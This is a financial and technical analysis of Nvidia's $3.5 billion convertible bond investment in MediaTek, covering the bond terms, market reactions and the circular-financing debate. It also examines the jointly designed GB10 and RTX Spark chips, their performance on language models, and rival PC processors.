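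The forgone interest can also be treated as the price of the right to convert. At 4% annual interest, a payment of $3.5 billion due in five years is worth about $2.88 billion today, so Nvidia in effect paid $0.62 billion for that right. The Black-Scholes formula, a standard way to value options, uses the current share price, the conversion price, the time left, interest, dividends and volatility (how much the share price tends to vary in a year). It gives a value of about $0.7 billion with volatility of 30% and about $0.94 billion with 40%. Neither volatility figure seems high for a share whose price had roughly quadrupled from its low within a year.

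Based on these figures, Nvidia appears to have got good terms, though the estimate is rough. The right to convert is worth less if MediaTek can redeem the bonds early, and Nvidia paid more for that right if lenders would normally charge MediaTek more than 4%.

UMC's bond sale also suggests that MediaTek's terms favored Nvidia. UMC's 2031 bonds have a conversion price 32.5% above the share price at the time, compared with MediaTek's 15%, and return slightly less than the buyers paid. With a 32.5% premium, Nvidia's bonds would convert into 21.3 million shares instead of 24.5 million. MediaTek might not have been able to get the same terms, because the companies differ and sold their bonds in different months. MediaTek was also raising more than twice as much money, and may have accepted a lower premium to place nearly all of its bonds with one buyer. KGI thinks the deal could bring Nvidia a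 high return even if it is only a financial investment.

Nvidia has little reason to convert as soon as it can. Converting early would give it dividends and votes, but it would lose the right to repayment if the shares later fell. The shares jumped to NT$4,315 the day after the announcement but remained below the conversion price.

### Why MediaTek borrowed

KGI's forecasts suggest why MediaTek would borrow $3.9 billion despite having more cash than debt. The brokerage expected MediaTek's operations to bring in NT$59 billion in cash in 2026, down from NT$163 billion in 2025, mainly because much more money would be tied up in inventory and unpaid customer bills. Dividends alone would take NT$86 billion.

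KGI says MediaTek will spend the proceeds mainly on securing supplies, especially chip substrates, and believes MediaTek is preparing for large-scale production of Google's TPUs between 2027 and 2029. If so, much of Nvidia's money will help MediaTek build chips that compete with Nvidia's own. NVLink Fusion customers would also benefit if MediaTek secured more supplies than Google needs.

MediaTek could have taken an ordinary loan instead. At 4%, the loan would have cost $156 million in interest in the first year, and existing shareholders would have kept all the gains from a rising share price. The bonds cost less than such a loan if the shares finish below NT$5,490, the same price at which Nvidia would match the return on a safe investment. At NT$6,600, MediaTek would give bondholders shares worth $5.7 billion for the $3.9 billion it borrowed. It would issue new shares rather than pay cash,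 so existing shareholders would own a smaller part of a more valuable company.

MediaTek could instead have sold new shares straight away. To raise $3.9 billion at the August 31 closing price, it would have had to issue 31.4 million shares, about 4 million more than the bonds can convert into, but it would never have had to repay the money. With the bonds, a low share price in 2031 would leave MediaTek owing $3.9 billion, probably when its business was doing badly and new money was harder to raise.

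### What the bonds do not give Nvidia

Bondholders don't vote at shareholder meetings, so Nvidia will have no votes from this investment unless it converts the bonds. It would then have about 1.5% of the votes, which is not enough to control MediaTek. Foreign investors already held 921 million MediaTek shares, or 57% of the total, when KGI published its note.

In its announcement, Nvidia did not mention a board seat or any right to approve MediaTek's decisions. Any influence it has over MediaTek is therefore more likely to come from their joint products and the parts that only Nvidia can supply.

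If Nvidia had bought $3.5 billion of shares outright, it would have had about 1.8% of the votes from the start. But if it had bought them on the stock market, the money would have gone to the shareholders who sold, not to MediaTek. The purchase would also have been slow and would probably have pushed up the price, because it was equivalent to more than four full days of trading at the average of about 6.6 million shares a day. MediaTek could have avoided both problems by issuing new shares directly to Nvidia, but Nvidia would then have had no protection against a fall in the share price.

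### Alphabet's purchase

Alphabet has not disclosed how many of the bonds it bought, but it bought less than $400 million worth. Nvidia's purchase left $400 million for everyone else, and MediaTek said that international institutional investors also took part, as Chang and Kao reported. The full $400 million would convert into 2.8 million shares, or 0.17% of MediaTek.

Amin Vahdat, Google's senior vice president for AI and infrastructure, described the purchase as a chance to invest in an excellent company, according to 台灣大紀元's *認購聯發科可轉債 Google副總裁：投資優秀公司機會*. Google also has a more specific interest, since MediaTek helps produce its TPUs and needs cash to secure parts for them. But Alphabet invested too little to make much difference to MediaTek's supplies, so it may have wanted mainly to show support for a supplier or to make a profit.

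Google used a different arrangement with Marvell, another of its chip suppliers. TrendForce reports that in August Marvell disclosed a deal that gives Google warrants (rights to buy shares at a preset price) for up to 58.97 million Marvell shares. Google earns most of them as it buys more from Marvell, in 240 steps that are each tied to $500 million of Marvell's revenue from custom products, for a total of $120 billion by fiscal 2033. The published terms of MediaTek's bonds don't depend on how many chips Google orders or on whether any customer chooses NVLink Fusion.

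## How investors reacted, and the charge of circular financing

MediaTek's shares rose 10%, the daily limit on Taiwan's stock exchange, to close at NT$4,315 on September 1, 2026, the first trading day after the announcement. The exchange's main index, the Taiex, gained 1.78% to 46,948.72, its highest close since July 1, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiex soars to 2-month closing high on Nvidia-MediaTek deal* (2026). MediaTek contributed about 190 points of the index's 820-point gain. TSMC, which accounts for more than 40% of the market's value, contributed about 280.

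The price limit probably kept MediaTek's shares from rising further. Newtalk reported that they reached the limit as soon as trading opened, and that buyers were queuing for over 10 million more shares. About 6.6 million shares trade on an average day. Some buyers may have ordered more than they wanted, since few orders are filled when a price is stuck at its limit.

The day's rise added about NT$626 billion ($19.8 billion) to MediaTek's market value, more than five times what Nvidia had lent it. Borrowing money on fair terms doesn't make a company more valuable, because it has to repay the money. Investors must therefore have expected the partnership to bring MediaTek more business, or have taken Nvidia's interest as a good sign about its existing business.

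Other chip designers rose too. Alchip, which competes with MediaTek for custom chip work, gained 4.91%, so investors don't seem to have expected MediaTek to take Alchip's customers. 三立新聞網's *乾爹闊氣！黃仁勳砸35億鎂注資「發哥」亮燈漲停 IC設計族群開香檳慶祝* reports that the designers ASIX and eMemory hit the 10% limit that morning, although neither was part of the announcement. Kevin Su of Hua Nan Securities told Focus Taiwan that the deal had improved the market's mood about AI in general.

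### MediaTek's price and the conversion price

Nvidia profits from converting its bonds only if MediaTek's shares trade above the conversion price of NT$4,513.75. The shares had already passed that price in June, during the Computex trade fair, when Focus Taiwan reported a close of NT$4,575.

| Date | MediaTek's closing price | Compared with the conversion price |
|---|---|---|
| September 23, 2025 | NT$1,375 | 70% below |
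| June 2, 2026 | NT$4,575 | 1.4% above |
| August 26, 2026 | NT$3,945 | 12.6% below |
| August 31, 2026 | NT$3,925 | 13.0% below |
| September 1, 2026 | NT$4,315 | 4.4% below |

The August 26 price comes from Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares end sharply higher ahead of Nvidia's results* (2026). The shares barely moved between then and the announcement, which suggests few investors knew about the deal in advance.

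On September 7 the shares rose another 8.4%, according to Trading Economics' *TAIEX Ends 1.7% Higher, Hits 11-Week High* (2026). That probably took them above the conversion price. They would have finished below it only if their previous close was under NT$4,164, and Trading Economics describes them as continuing to surge. But Nvidia can't convert until about December 8, and an early September price is a poor guide to the price of such a volatile share three months later.

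Most of MediaTek's gains in 2026 came before the deal. The Reuters report that TechCentral published on September 2 put MediaTek's rise since the start of the year at close to 200%, including a 10% gain on September 1. Other chip stocks had made similar gains. At the end of August, International Business Times' *NVIDIA's Record Quarter Confirms Chipmakers Are Winning the AI Boom* (2026) put Marvell's gain at 185% and the memory maker Micron's at 220%.

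### Nvidia's shares

Nvidia's shares fell 4.57% on Friday, August 28, according to 每日经济新闻's *纳指收跌0.5% 芯片股走弱 英伟达跌超4%* (2026). Nieuws.nl's *Wall Street sluit lager na toespraak Warsh, Nvidia bij verliezers* (2026) also lists Nvidia among that day's losers. This was the last trading day before the MediaTek deal was announced, so the fall was not a reaction to it.

The likelier cause is a speech that day by Kevin Warsh, chair of the US Federal Reserve. Warsh called the latest inflation numbers "more concerning", and investors took this as a hint that interest rates would rise, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower after Fed chair's Jackson Hole remarks* (2026). Higher rates reduce the present value of profits years away, which tends to hurt fast-growing companies most. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell 3.47%, and Arm fell more than 6%.

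Some of Nvidia's shareholders were probably also taking profits. The shares had jumped 8.74% the day before, after the company's quarterly results (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks climb after strong Nvidia earnings*, 2026). Over the two days, they rose 3.8%.

The S&P 500 fell 0.26% and the Nasdaq Composite fell 0.29% on August 31, the day of the announcement, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Lower as Dow Leads the Selling on August 31* (2026). Focus Taiwan attributed the losses to rising oil prices and tension in the Middle East. The next day, Nvidia's shares were down 1.56% in German trading, at €187.12, according to wallstreetONLINE's *NVIDIA Aktie fällt auf 187,12€* (2026). The Nasdaq 100, an index of large technology companies, was down 1.4% at about the same time.

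There is little sign that the deal moved Nvidia's shares. A large move would have been surprising, because $3.5 billion is less than 4% of the $96.2 billion in revenue Nvidia had just reported for a single quarter.

### What analysts made of the deal

Ryan Shrout told GamesBeat that the deal would be worth more to Nvidia over time than the $3.5 billion, because Nvidia would still earn money from XPUs that replace its GPUs. Patrick Moorhead said that each XPU using NVLink helps establish NVLink as a standard for scale-up networks.

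Both arguments depend on customers choosing NVLink through MediaTek, and neither company has named one. But the partnership could pay off for Nvidia with much less business than Shrout expects. Nvidia has lent the $3.5 billion and should get it back if it doesn't convert the debt into shares, so its cost is mainly the interest it gives up, about $0.76 billion over five years at 4%.

Joe Tigay, who manages the Rational Equity Armor Fund, likes the deal's structure because it gives Nvidia a creditor's protection, a possible gain on the shares and a stronger partner without requiring it to buy the whole company, according to Benzinga's *Nvidia's $3.5 Billion MediaTek Deal Revives the 'Circular Financing' Debate* (2026). He also defends Nvidia's investments more generally. He argues that Nvidia would fail anyway if AI failed, so it should use its cash to expand the industry while it can.

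The second argument is weaker because AI spending could slow without collapsing, and Nvidia would then be better off with cash than with stakes in companies hurt by the same slowdown. Benzinga reports that critics worry Nvidia's growing commitments could spread losses among its partners if companies adopt AI more slowly than expected.

Ehsan (2026), in *Jensen Huang Says the $3.5 Billion MediaTek Deal Is Not Circular*, sees the deal as a response to competition, citing Broadcom, whose AI revenue rose 143% to $11 billion in its latest quarter. Huang called the partnership "a decade long", which Ehsan takes as evidence that Nvidia wants a position in markets where its standard GPUs do less well, including cars, small devices and low-power AI. Ehsan's interpretation fits Nvidia's reasons for offering NVLink Fusion, though the August announcement didn't commit either company to ten years.

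Analysts' views on MediaTek were mostly favorable. Industry analysts saw MediaTek as the clearest beneficiary, according to an *Economic Daily News* report cited by TrendForce, and thought TSMC was also likely to gain because it makes most of the chips involved. Two months later, *MediaTek targets global AI leadership as Nvidia invests US$3.5 billion* (Liu, 2026) described the purchases by Nvidia and Alphabet as a sign of confidence in MediaTek as well as a source of money. The main doubt was about competition, since Broadcom and Marvell remain strong and hyperscalers like to have several suppliers.

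### How circular financing works

Rooprai placed the MediaTek deal in a series in which Nvidia has funded companies that build on its technology. That description covers a wide range of deals. Critics of circular financing are most worried about a narrower group, in which Nvidia funds a company that uses the money to buy Nvidia's GPUs:

Nvidia's investment → AI company → payment for GPUs → Nvidia's revenue

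Suppose Nvidia pays $10 billion for shares in an AI company, which spends the whole sum on Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so the GPUs cost it $2.5 billion to make. Nvidia has its $10 billion back, and it reports $10 billion of revenue and $7.5 billion of gross profit. In effect, it has exchanged chips that cost $2.5 billion for a stake in the AI company. If the AI company fails, Nvidia has to write off the $10 billion stake, which turns the $7.5 billion profit into a $2.5 billion loss.

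Whether the sale was misleading depends on who else wanted the GPUs. If other customers were waiting to pay cash for them, Nvidia would have earned the same revenue without the investment. If nobody else wanted them, the investment created the sale, and investors who saw the revenue would have overestimated demand. Outsiders can't easily rule out the second possibility, because a company's accounts don't show which sales it would have made anyway.

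In July 2026, Fortune (2026) described persistent chip shortages, which suggests that there were other buyers. But it also reported that chip shares had fallen sharply because investors doubted that AI companies could keep spending so much. Those doubts matter more to Nvidia as it grows, because its customers have to find the money for that growth. In late August, Nvidia forecast 70% revenue growth for the following year.

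The clearest case is OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In September 2025, Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages. OpenAI was to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan Semiconductor reaches record high on tech rally* (2025). Investors welcomed the news at the time. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares hit new high, led by TSMC on Nvidia-Open AI deal* reports that Nvidia's shares rose 3.97%. It also quotes an analyst who said the deal's purpose was to buy advanced data center chips.

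### Nvidia's other investments

A year later, by Ehsan's account, Nvidia had committed nearly $50 billion to all the leading AI developers combined, so it had not committed the full $100 billion to OpenAI. It had also helped raise more than $500 billion from outside investors, including Apollo, BlackRock and Blackstone. Ehsan writes that some of this capital ends up paying for Nvidia's chips.

The table compares the MediaTek deal with some of Nvidia's other commitments to customers and partners.

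| Recipient | Date | Amount | Form | Link to Nvidia's products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2025 | Up to $100 billion planned | Investment in stages | OpenAI was to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems |
| Intel | September 2025 | $5 billion | Shares | Intel is to make CPUs that connect to Nvidia's GPUs |
| Marvell | March 2026 | $2 billion | Shares | Marvell offers custom XPUs and networking for NVLink Fusion |
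| OpenAI | August 2026 | Up to $105 billion | Guarantee of a data center lease | Supports a data center in Ohio for OpenAI's computing |
| MediaTek | August 2026 | $3.5 billion | Convertible bonds | MediaTek offers NVLink Fusion and designs PC and car chips with Nvidia |

Unlike the investments, the lease guarantee normally requires Nvidia to pay only if the tenant, OpenAI, fails to pay its rent. The guarantee makes the project safer for the landlord and its lenders, so OpenAI can get a data center that might otherwise be too risky to finance. If Nvidia did have to pay, it would probably be at a bad time, because anything that left OpenAI unable to pay its rent would likely hurt GPU sales too.

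Marvell's deal with Nvidia is the closest match to MediaTek's. When Marvell (2026) announced Nvidia's investment on March 31, it also agreed to supply custom XPUs and networking that work with NVLink Fusion, and to develop optical links with Nvidia. The main financial difference is that Nvidia bought shares in Marvell, according to SiliconANGLE, but bonds from MediaTek. Nvidia would lose money if Marvell's shares fell below the price it paid, whereas it can ask MediaTek to repay the bonds.

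Nvidia's investment in Intel looked like a possible threat to MediaTek, since Intel and MediaTek both design CPUs to go with Nvidia's graphics technology. mashdigi's *NVIDIA's investment in Intel has no impact on MediaTek* reports that MediaTek dismissed the concern, saying that its work with Nvidia was based on complementary technology. In both deals, Nvidia was investing in a company that could bring its technology into more products. IEEE ComSoc's *Nvidia–MediaTek Deepen AI Platform Collaboration* describes the MediaTek investment as extending this approach to custom chips and advanced packaging.

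### How money could return to Nvidia

MediaTek designs chips and has no obvious need for large numbers of GPUs. KGI expects it to spend most of the bond money on substrates and other scarce supplies, which it buys from companies other than Nvidia.

MediaTek's chief executive, Tsai, gave a somewhat different account. Ehsan quotes him as saying that the proceeds would help to "make those things happen better and further" and that the collaboration agreements with Nvidia were the key. If "those things" meant the joint projects, some of the money could pay for engineering work on chips that contain Nvidia's parts. This would be closer to the circular financing that critics describe, although most of that money would go first to MediaTek's engineers and suppliers.

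Nvidia could later earn money directly from MediaTek if MediaTek, rather than its customer, buys the NVLink Fusion chiplets. MediaTek presumably also pays Nvidia for the graphics chiplet in its Dimensity Auto car chips.

The hyperscaler that owns the XPUs would probably pay Nvidia much more, because it would need Nvidia's switches and might add CPUs and network cards. But that money would come from the hyperscaler's own business and lenders, not from Nvidia's loan to MediaTek.

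Nvidia has not said how much revenue it will earn from each XPU. The table uses three assumed amounts, covering both the chiplet and the other equipment, to show how many XPUs would bring in $3.5 billion.

| Nvidia's revenue per XPU | XPUs needed | Racks of 72 XPUs |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 3.5 million | About 48,600 |
| $2,000 | 1.75 million | About 24,300 |
| $10,000 | 350,000 | About 4,900 |

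MediaTek expects about $16 billion from its first accelerator in 2027. At an illustrative price of $10,000 each, that would be 1.6 million chips. If Nvidia's own sales came to $1,000 per XPU, it would need orders for more than twice that many chips to match its $3.5 billion investment. If they came to $10,000 per XPU, one large customer might be enough. The first systems built on the full platform are unlikely before 2028, so these sales can't have raised the revenue Nvidia reported in 2026.

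The investment is too small to make demand for Nvidia's products look much stronger than it is. Even if all $3.5 billion came back to Nvidia as sales within a year, it would make up less than 1% of the company's annual revenue at the latest quarter's rate.

The link between the loan and any later sales is also weak. MediaTek had been part of the NVLink Fusion program for more than a year before it sold the bonds, and the published terms don't reward it for signing up NVLink customers. MediaTek does have a reason to stay on good terms with Nvidia, which supplies it with technology and holds most of its bonds. That could lead MediaTek to recommend NVLink to a customer that would have done as well with UALink, the rival standard it also supports. This would be a fair concern about competition, but not a case of Nvidia paying for its own sales.

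Tigay similarly calls the deal "less circular than Nvidia financing a customer" but notes that Nvidia is still using its own money to speed up the growth of its ecosystem. The deal fits Rooprai's broad description of Nvidia financing businesses that build around its technology. However, it does not involve a buyer that relies on Nvidia's support to pay for Nvidia's products, which is what makes the OpenAI case worrying.

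A slump in AI spending would still hurt both companies at once. Nvidia's sales would shrink, and MediaTek's shares would probably fall, leaving Nvidia's right to convert worth little. But MediaTek had more cash than debt at the end of 2025 and earns money from phones, televisions and other products, so it would probably be able to repay Nvidia. The guarantee for OpenAI's lease could cost Nvidia up to 30 times as much as it lent MediaTek, and OpenAI has no comparable older business to support it.

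### Nvidia's reply

Huang rejected the charge in a joint interview with Tsai on Bloomberg TV on September 1, saying of MediaTek that "they do their own business and we do our own business". He added that the company was "incredibly profitable".

The first reason doesn't prove much, since a company that buys GPUs with Nvidia's money also has its own business. The second is better because a profitable company can pay for Nvidia's parts out of its earnings, and MediaTek could have adopted NVLink Fusion without borrowing from Nvidia.

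According to Benzinga, Nvidia answers the wider criticism by saying that its investments are part of a long-term strategy to build up its AI platform and aren't simply meant to sell more chips. This reasonably describes the deals with MediaTek and Marvell, which help other companies' processors work with Nvidia's equipment. It is less convincing for investments in AI developers that buy GPUs in huge numbers, because expanding the platform there largely means selling more chips. Huang's point about profits also doesn't help much if those developers need outside capital to pay for their computing.

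## The jointly designed chips for PCs and desktop AI computers

Nvidia and MediaTek have yet to name an XPU customer, but a chip they designed together, GB10, has been on the market since October 2025. It is the processor in DGX Spark, a small desktop computer that Nvidia sells to developers who want to run AI models on their own machines. RTX Spark, which went on sale a year later, puts nearly the same chip into Windows laptops and compact desktops.

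### The two halves of GB10

GB10 has two dies in one package, which Nvidia (2025) described at Hot Chips, an annual conference for chip engineers. The "S-die" holds 20 Arm CPU cores, the memory controller, and the connections to storage and other devices. The "G-die" holds a GPU with the Blackwell architecture, which Nvidia also uses in data centers. TSMC makes both dies on its 3-nanometer process. TechInsights' *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (from DGX Spark) Advanced Packaging (Chiplet) Analysis* (2025) identifies the package as a version of CoWoS, TSMC's packaging technology.

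The GPU has no memory of its own and shares memory with the CPU. According to *Ripple* (2026), a paper on dividing such chips between CPU and GPU work, the GPU's requests for data cross NVLink-C2C, the coherent short-range link, to the S-die, where memory controllers fetch the data. Nvidia puts the link's total bandwidth at about 600 gigabytes per second. If that is 300 in each direction, the link can carry data about as fast as the memory supplies it.

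Sharing memory lets the GPU use nearly all of a large, fairly cheap pool, but the CPU and GPU then compete for bandwidth. Server processors often have controls that reserve some bandwidth for urgent work, but *Ripple* reports that GB10's firmware doesn't enable them. In the paper's tests, running a model on the GPU slowed time-sensitive tasks on the CPU. Someone running an AI agent in the background could notice other programs slow down too.

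### Which company designed what

According to Nvidia's slides, MediaTek implemented the CPU and memory subsystem, and Nvidia implemented the GPU. Nvidia also gave MediaTek finished circuit designs to build into the S-die, including the C2C link and a display controller, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Outlines GB10 SoC Architecture at Hot Chips 2025* (2025).

ServeTheHome confirms that the CPU cores are standard Arm designs, not ones MediaTek designed from scratch. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Officially Enters PC Market* (2026) lists ten fast Cortex-X925 cores and ten Cortex-A725 cores, which are more efficient. Nvidia calls this CPU "Grace", the name of its earlier server processor, although the server version uses different Arm cores.

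| Part of GB10 | Designer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| CPU cores | Arm | ServeTheHome, HotHardware |
| CPU and memory subsystem on the S-die | MediaTek | Nvidia |
| C2C link and display controller on the S-die | Nvidia; MediaTek integrated them | Nvidia, ServeTheHome |
| GPU die | Nvidia | Nvidia |

Physical evidence also points to MediaTek's role. When TechInsights took the chip apart for its *Technical Report* (2026), it found MediaTek's name and the date August 28, 2024 on the CPU die. If MediaTek finished the layout on that date, DGX Spark reached customers about 14 months later.

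ServeTheHome's article on the August deal says MediaTek did most of GB10's development. Nvidia (2026) says only that MediaTek "collaborated" on the custom CPU design for the closely related RTX Spark. MediaTek may well have done most of the work specific to GB10, since the S-die contains so many different parts. But the GPU, which does most of the AI calculations, uses an architecture Nvidia had already developed for other products.

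Nvidia took a risk by relying on another company's memory controller, because a slow or faulty one would have held back its GPU. The two companies modeled the GPU's memory traffic in advance and tested the hardware and software together in emulation. ServeTheHome reports that the first version of the silicon worked without a redesign. The project gave MediaTek experience with NVLink-C2C, one of the three parts of the platform it will now offer to XPU customers.

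### What the specifications mean

| Feature | GB10 in DGX Spark |
|---|---|
| CPU | 20 Arm cores in two clusters of ten |
| GPU | 6,144 CUDA cores, Nvidia's basic arithmetic units |
| Memory | 128 GB of LPDDR5X, a low-power type common in laptops and phones |
| Memory bandwidth | 273 GB per second |
| Stated AI performance | 1 petaflop (a quadrillion operations per second) in NVFP4 |
| Power rating | 140 watts |

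Some sources give a memory bandwidth of 301 gigabytes per second, which is the most the chip supports. Its memory interface is 256 bits (32 bytes) wide and can make up to 9.4 billion transfers per second. DGX Spark's listed bandwidth of 273 gigabytes per second implies about 8.5 billion transfers per second.

The petaflop figure applies only to NVFP4, a number format that stores each value in four bits and adds scaling factors shared by small groups of values. For ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, Nvidia lists 31 trillion operations per second, about one thirty-second as many. The petaflop figure probably also depends on sparsity, a technique that doubles the theoretical speed by skipping some of the zeros in a model. In its slides, Nvidia labels the four-bit figure for its data center GPU "dense", meaning without sparsity, but not the one for GB10.

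Nvidia says DGX Spark can run models with up to 200 billion parameters. At four bits each, that many parameters take up 100 gigabytes, which leaves some memory for the conversation and other programs. Two machines connected by cable can hold a model with 405 billion parameters.

### How fast it runs language models

The table shows test results from LMSYS, a research organization, and Ollama, which makes a program for running models locally. Both tested GPT-OSS, a pair of models that OpenAI released for anyone to download. Speeds are in tokens per second.

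| Model | Tester and software | Reading the prompt | Writing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | LMSYS (2025), Ollama | 2,053 | 49.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Ollama's *NVIDIA DGX Spark performance* | 3,224 | 58.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Ollama | 1,169 | 41.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Ollama | 1,894 | 24.3 |

Three weeks after its first test, LMSYS reported that the 20-billion-parameter model ran at about 70 tokens per second with different software (*Optimizing GPT-OSS on NVIDIA DGX Spark*, 2025). The tests used different prompts, so the software may not explain all of the improvement.

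At the speeds in the table, GPT-OSS 120B would take under nine seconds to read a 10,000-token document and 24 seconds to write a 1,000-token answer. Memory bandwidth limits writing much more than reading, as it does on an XPU.

A dense model with 70 billion parameters uses all of them for each token. In NVFP4, each parameter takes up about 4.5 bits including the scaling factors, for a total of 39 gigabytes. The model fits easily in memory, but reading it once at 273 gigabytes per second takes 0.14 seconds, so the chip can generate at most seven tokens per second for one user.

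Bhimani, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters*, tested 17 versions of various models on two ASUS computers with GB10 chips. Dense models ran close to the bandwidth limit, taking 12% to 27% longer per token than the minimum it allows. The 70-billion-parameter model would therefore generate about six tokens per second, and better software could speed it up only slightly unless it reduced the amount of data the model reads.

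Mixture-of-experts models reduce the amount of data the chip must read per token, because they use only some of their parameters for each one. GPT-OSS 120B is a mixture-of-experts model, which is why it generates text faster than Gemma 3, a dense model a tenth of its size. At 41 tokens per second, the chip can read at most 6.6 gigabytes per token, although the whole model takes up about 60.

The GB10 chip in DGX Spark differs from a data center GPU mostly in memory bandwidth. Nvidia's slides list 288 gigabytes of memory for Blackwell Ultra, a little over twice as much as DGX Spark has, and a bandwidth of up to 8 terabytes per second, 29 times as much. Blackwell Ultra can read its entire memory in 0.04 seconds, while GB10 takes almost half a second.

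### Getting more out of the same memory

Bhimani and colleagues split each layer of a model between two DGX Sparks and got a median of 1.59 times the peak output of one. The machines have to exchange results over a 200-gigabit connection, which carries 25 gigabytes per second, less than a tenth of the memory bandwidth. Changing the parameters from 16 bits to NVFP4 on a single machine reduced the time per token more than adding a second machine at 16 bits did.

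*Hibana* (Emara, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents software written specifically for chips like GB10. The program stores many parameters in about three bits, drafts several tokens at a time for the main model to check, and makes simultaneous requests use the same experts where possible. With 16 requests running, sharing experts raised total output from 330 to 550 tokens per second and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. Output per request was still only about 34 tokens per second. In the developers' own tests, the program completed up to 3.4 times as many agent tasks per hour as established alternatives.

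The models that fit on desktop AI computers have also improved. Emara and colleagues note that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model that fits on one DGX Spark, scores higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a widely used index of AI capability. A model at GPT-5.5's level became small enough to fit about four months after GPT-5.5 came out. This helps both companies' case for local AI computing, because better models make the same hardware more useful.

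### How RTX Spark differs

Nvidia unveiled RTX Spark on June 1, 2026, at an event alongside the Computex trade fair. The full version, codenamed N1X, has the same 20 CPU cores and 6,144 CUDA cores as GB10. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Computex 2026 Keynote* (2026), Nvidia told reporters that RTX Spark was "based on the same system" as DGX Spark but adapted for Windows, games and creative work. DGX Spark runs a version of Linux.

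RTX Spark uses at most about 80 watts, compared with GB10's 140. StorageReview expected performance to vary between laptops with identical chips, because thinner cases remove less heat. This heat limit should affect games and the processing of long prompts more than text generation, which depends mainly on memory bandwidth. RTX Spark's listed bandwidth of 300 gigabytes per second is slightly higher than DGX Spark's.

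RTX Spark computers come with 16 to 128 gigabytes of memory, so some won't be able to hold the large models that Nvidia uses to promote the chip. The laptops also lack the fast network card that connects two DGX Sparks. The compact desktops have 10-gigabit Ethernet, which is a twentieth as fast as that card.

*NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks* (Chiappetta, 2026) reports that laptops went on sale on October 16, 2026, with prices for the N1X starting at $2,599. The laptops include Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra and the ASUS ProArt P16, and Nvidia also lists Dell, HP, Lenovo and MSI as makers of RTX Spark computers. Compact desktops from ASUS, Dell and MSI followed on November 18, according to Nvidia's announcement, *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now* (Walker, 2026). Acer, Gigabyte, HP and Microsoft also plan to sell desktops.

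A smaller chip, the N1, could go into cheaper computers. Nvidia's roadmap lists it at 400 trillion AI operations per second, 40% of the N1X's speed. HotHardware relays rumors of 10 or 12 CPU cores, up to 64 gigabytes of memory and a 128-bit memory interface. At the same memory speed, that interface would have half the N1X's bandwidth, so AI models would generate text half as fast. Before the launch, HWCooling cited reports that N1 laptops might start at $1,799.

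### Windows programs and games on Arm

Most Windows programs were written for x86, the family of processors that Intel and AMD make. RTX Spark can run many of them through Prism, Microsoft's emulator, which translates their instructions for Arm processors. Translation takes extra processing, and Walker says the new Arm version of Adobe's Illustrator runs up to 30% faster than the emulated version. InDesign also has an Arm version now.

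Emulation doesn't work for kernel drivers, which run in the most protected part of Windows. HotHardware explains that developers have to rebuild these drivers for Arm. Many online games rely on anti-cheat programs that include them, so a game may not run even if the chip is fast enough. Nvidia said in June that it had worked with all the major anti-cheat companies, but in October Chiappetta still listed incompatible anti-cheat software among the chip's weaknesses.

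Nvidia promised that the chip would run big-budget games at 1440p and more than 100 frames per second using DLSS, which renders part of the image and uses AI to fill in the rest. The company also compared the chip with its RTX 5070 laptop GPU, but warned that results would vary by task.

### Reviews and sales

Reviewers mostly liked RTX Spark for AI but were less convinced by other uses. Chiappetta praised the GPU, AI performance and multi-core CPU speed, but criticized the price and slow single-core performance. Tom's Hardware's *We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra* praised the chip's local AI performance but said gaming "isn't its strong suit". Bray (2026) called the chip "pretty darn good" in *Asus ProArt P16 (2026) review*.

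The chip's weak single-core performance comes from the half that MediaTek implemented, though the most likely cause is the choice of Arm cores. PC Gamer's *Nvidia may have announced the RTX Spark* points out that one of the two core types was a generation old at the unveiling and the other was two generations old.

*ASUS laptops with NVIDIA RTX Spark chips are in high demand* (Hunt, 2026) reported that ASUS said in August that the market's response had "far exceeded our expectations". ASUS was referring to interest from retailers, two months before anyone could buy the laptops. MediaTek's accounts don't show how strong demand is, because the company doesn't report PC chips separately.

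The memory shortage could hold sales back. A computer with 128 gigabytes has several times as much memory as an ordinary laptop, and HotHardware called this a "horrible time" to enter the market. Nvidia and MediaTek may sell more of the configurations with less memory, which are less suited to AI.

### Rival PC chips

Apple offers the closest alternative to RTX Spark for many buyers, since its chips also combine Arm cores and a GPU with shared memory. The company EXO compared DGX Spark with a Mac Studio that has an M3 Ultra chip, according to the software developer Simon Willison. The Mac's memory bandwidth is 819 gigabytes per second, three times that of DGX Spark, so it should generate text much faster. DGX Spark can do almost four times as much arithmetic, which helps it process long prompts.

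A smaller Mac can also be enough. Raschka's *DGX Spark and Mac Mini for Local PyTorch Development* found that running models on the DGX Spark felt similar to using a Mac mini, though the DGX Spark's larger memory could hold bigger models. Reviewers disagree about laptops. Endicott's (2026) *RTX Spark laptops are being called MacBook Pro killers* collected favorable comparisons with Apple's MacBook Pro, while Tom's Guide's *I've been living with Nvidia's RTX Spark for a week* rejected the "MacBook Pro killer" label and called the chip "much weirder".

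AMD's Strix Halo has a large GPU, shared memory and x86 cores, which run ordinary Windows programs without emulation. In *DGX Spark vs. Strix Halo*, a post on the forum of computer maker Framework, a user reported that GPT-OSS 120B took 22 seconds to load on the AMD machine and 100 seconds on DGX Spark. This was a single early test, and software could account for much of the gap.

Nvidia's main advantage over Apple and AMD is CUDA, the software that most AI developers use with Nvidia GPUs. A developer can test a program on DGX Spark and run it in a data center with few changes. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lays out RTX Spark roadmap for laptops and desktop PCs* (2026) says Apple and AMD lack such a broad software foundation. CUDA matters less than speed and price to someone who only wants to chat with a model.

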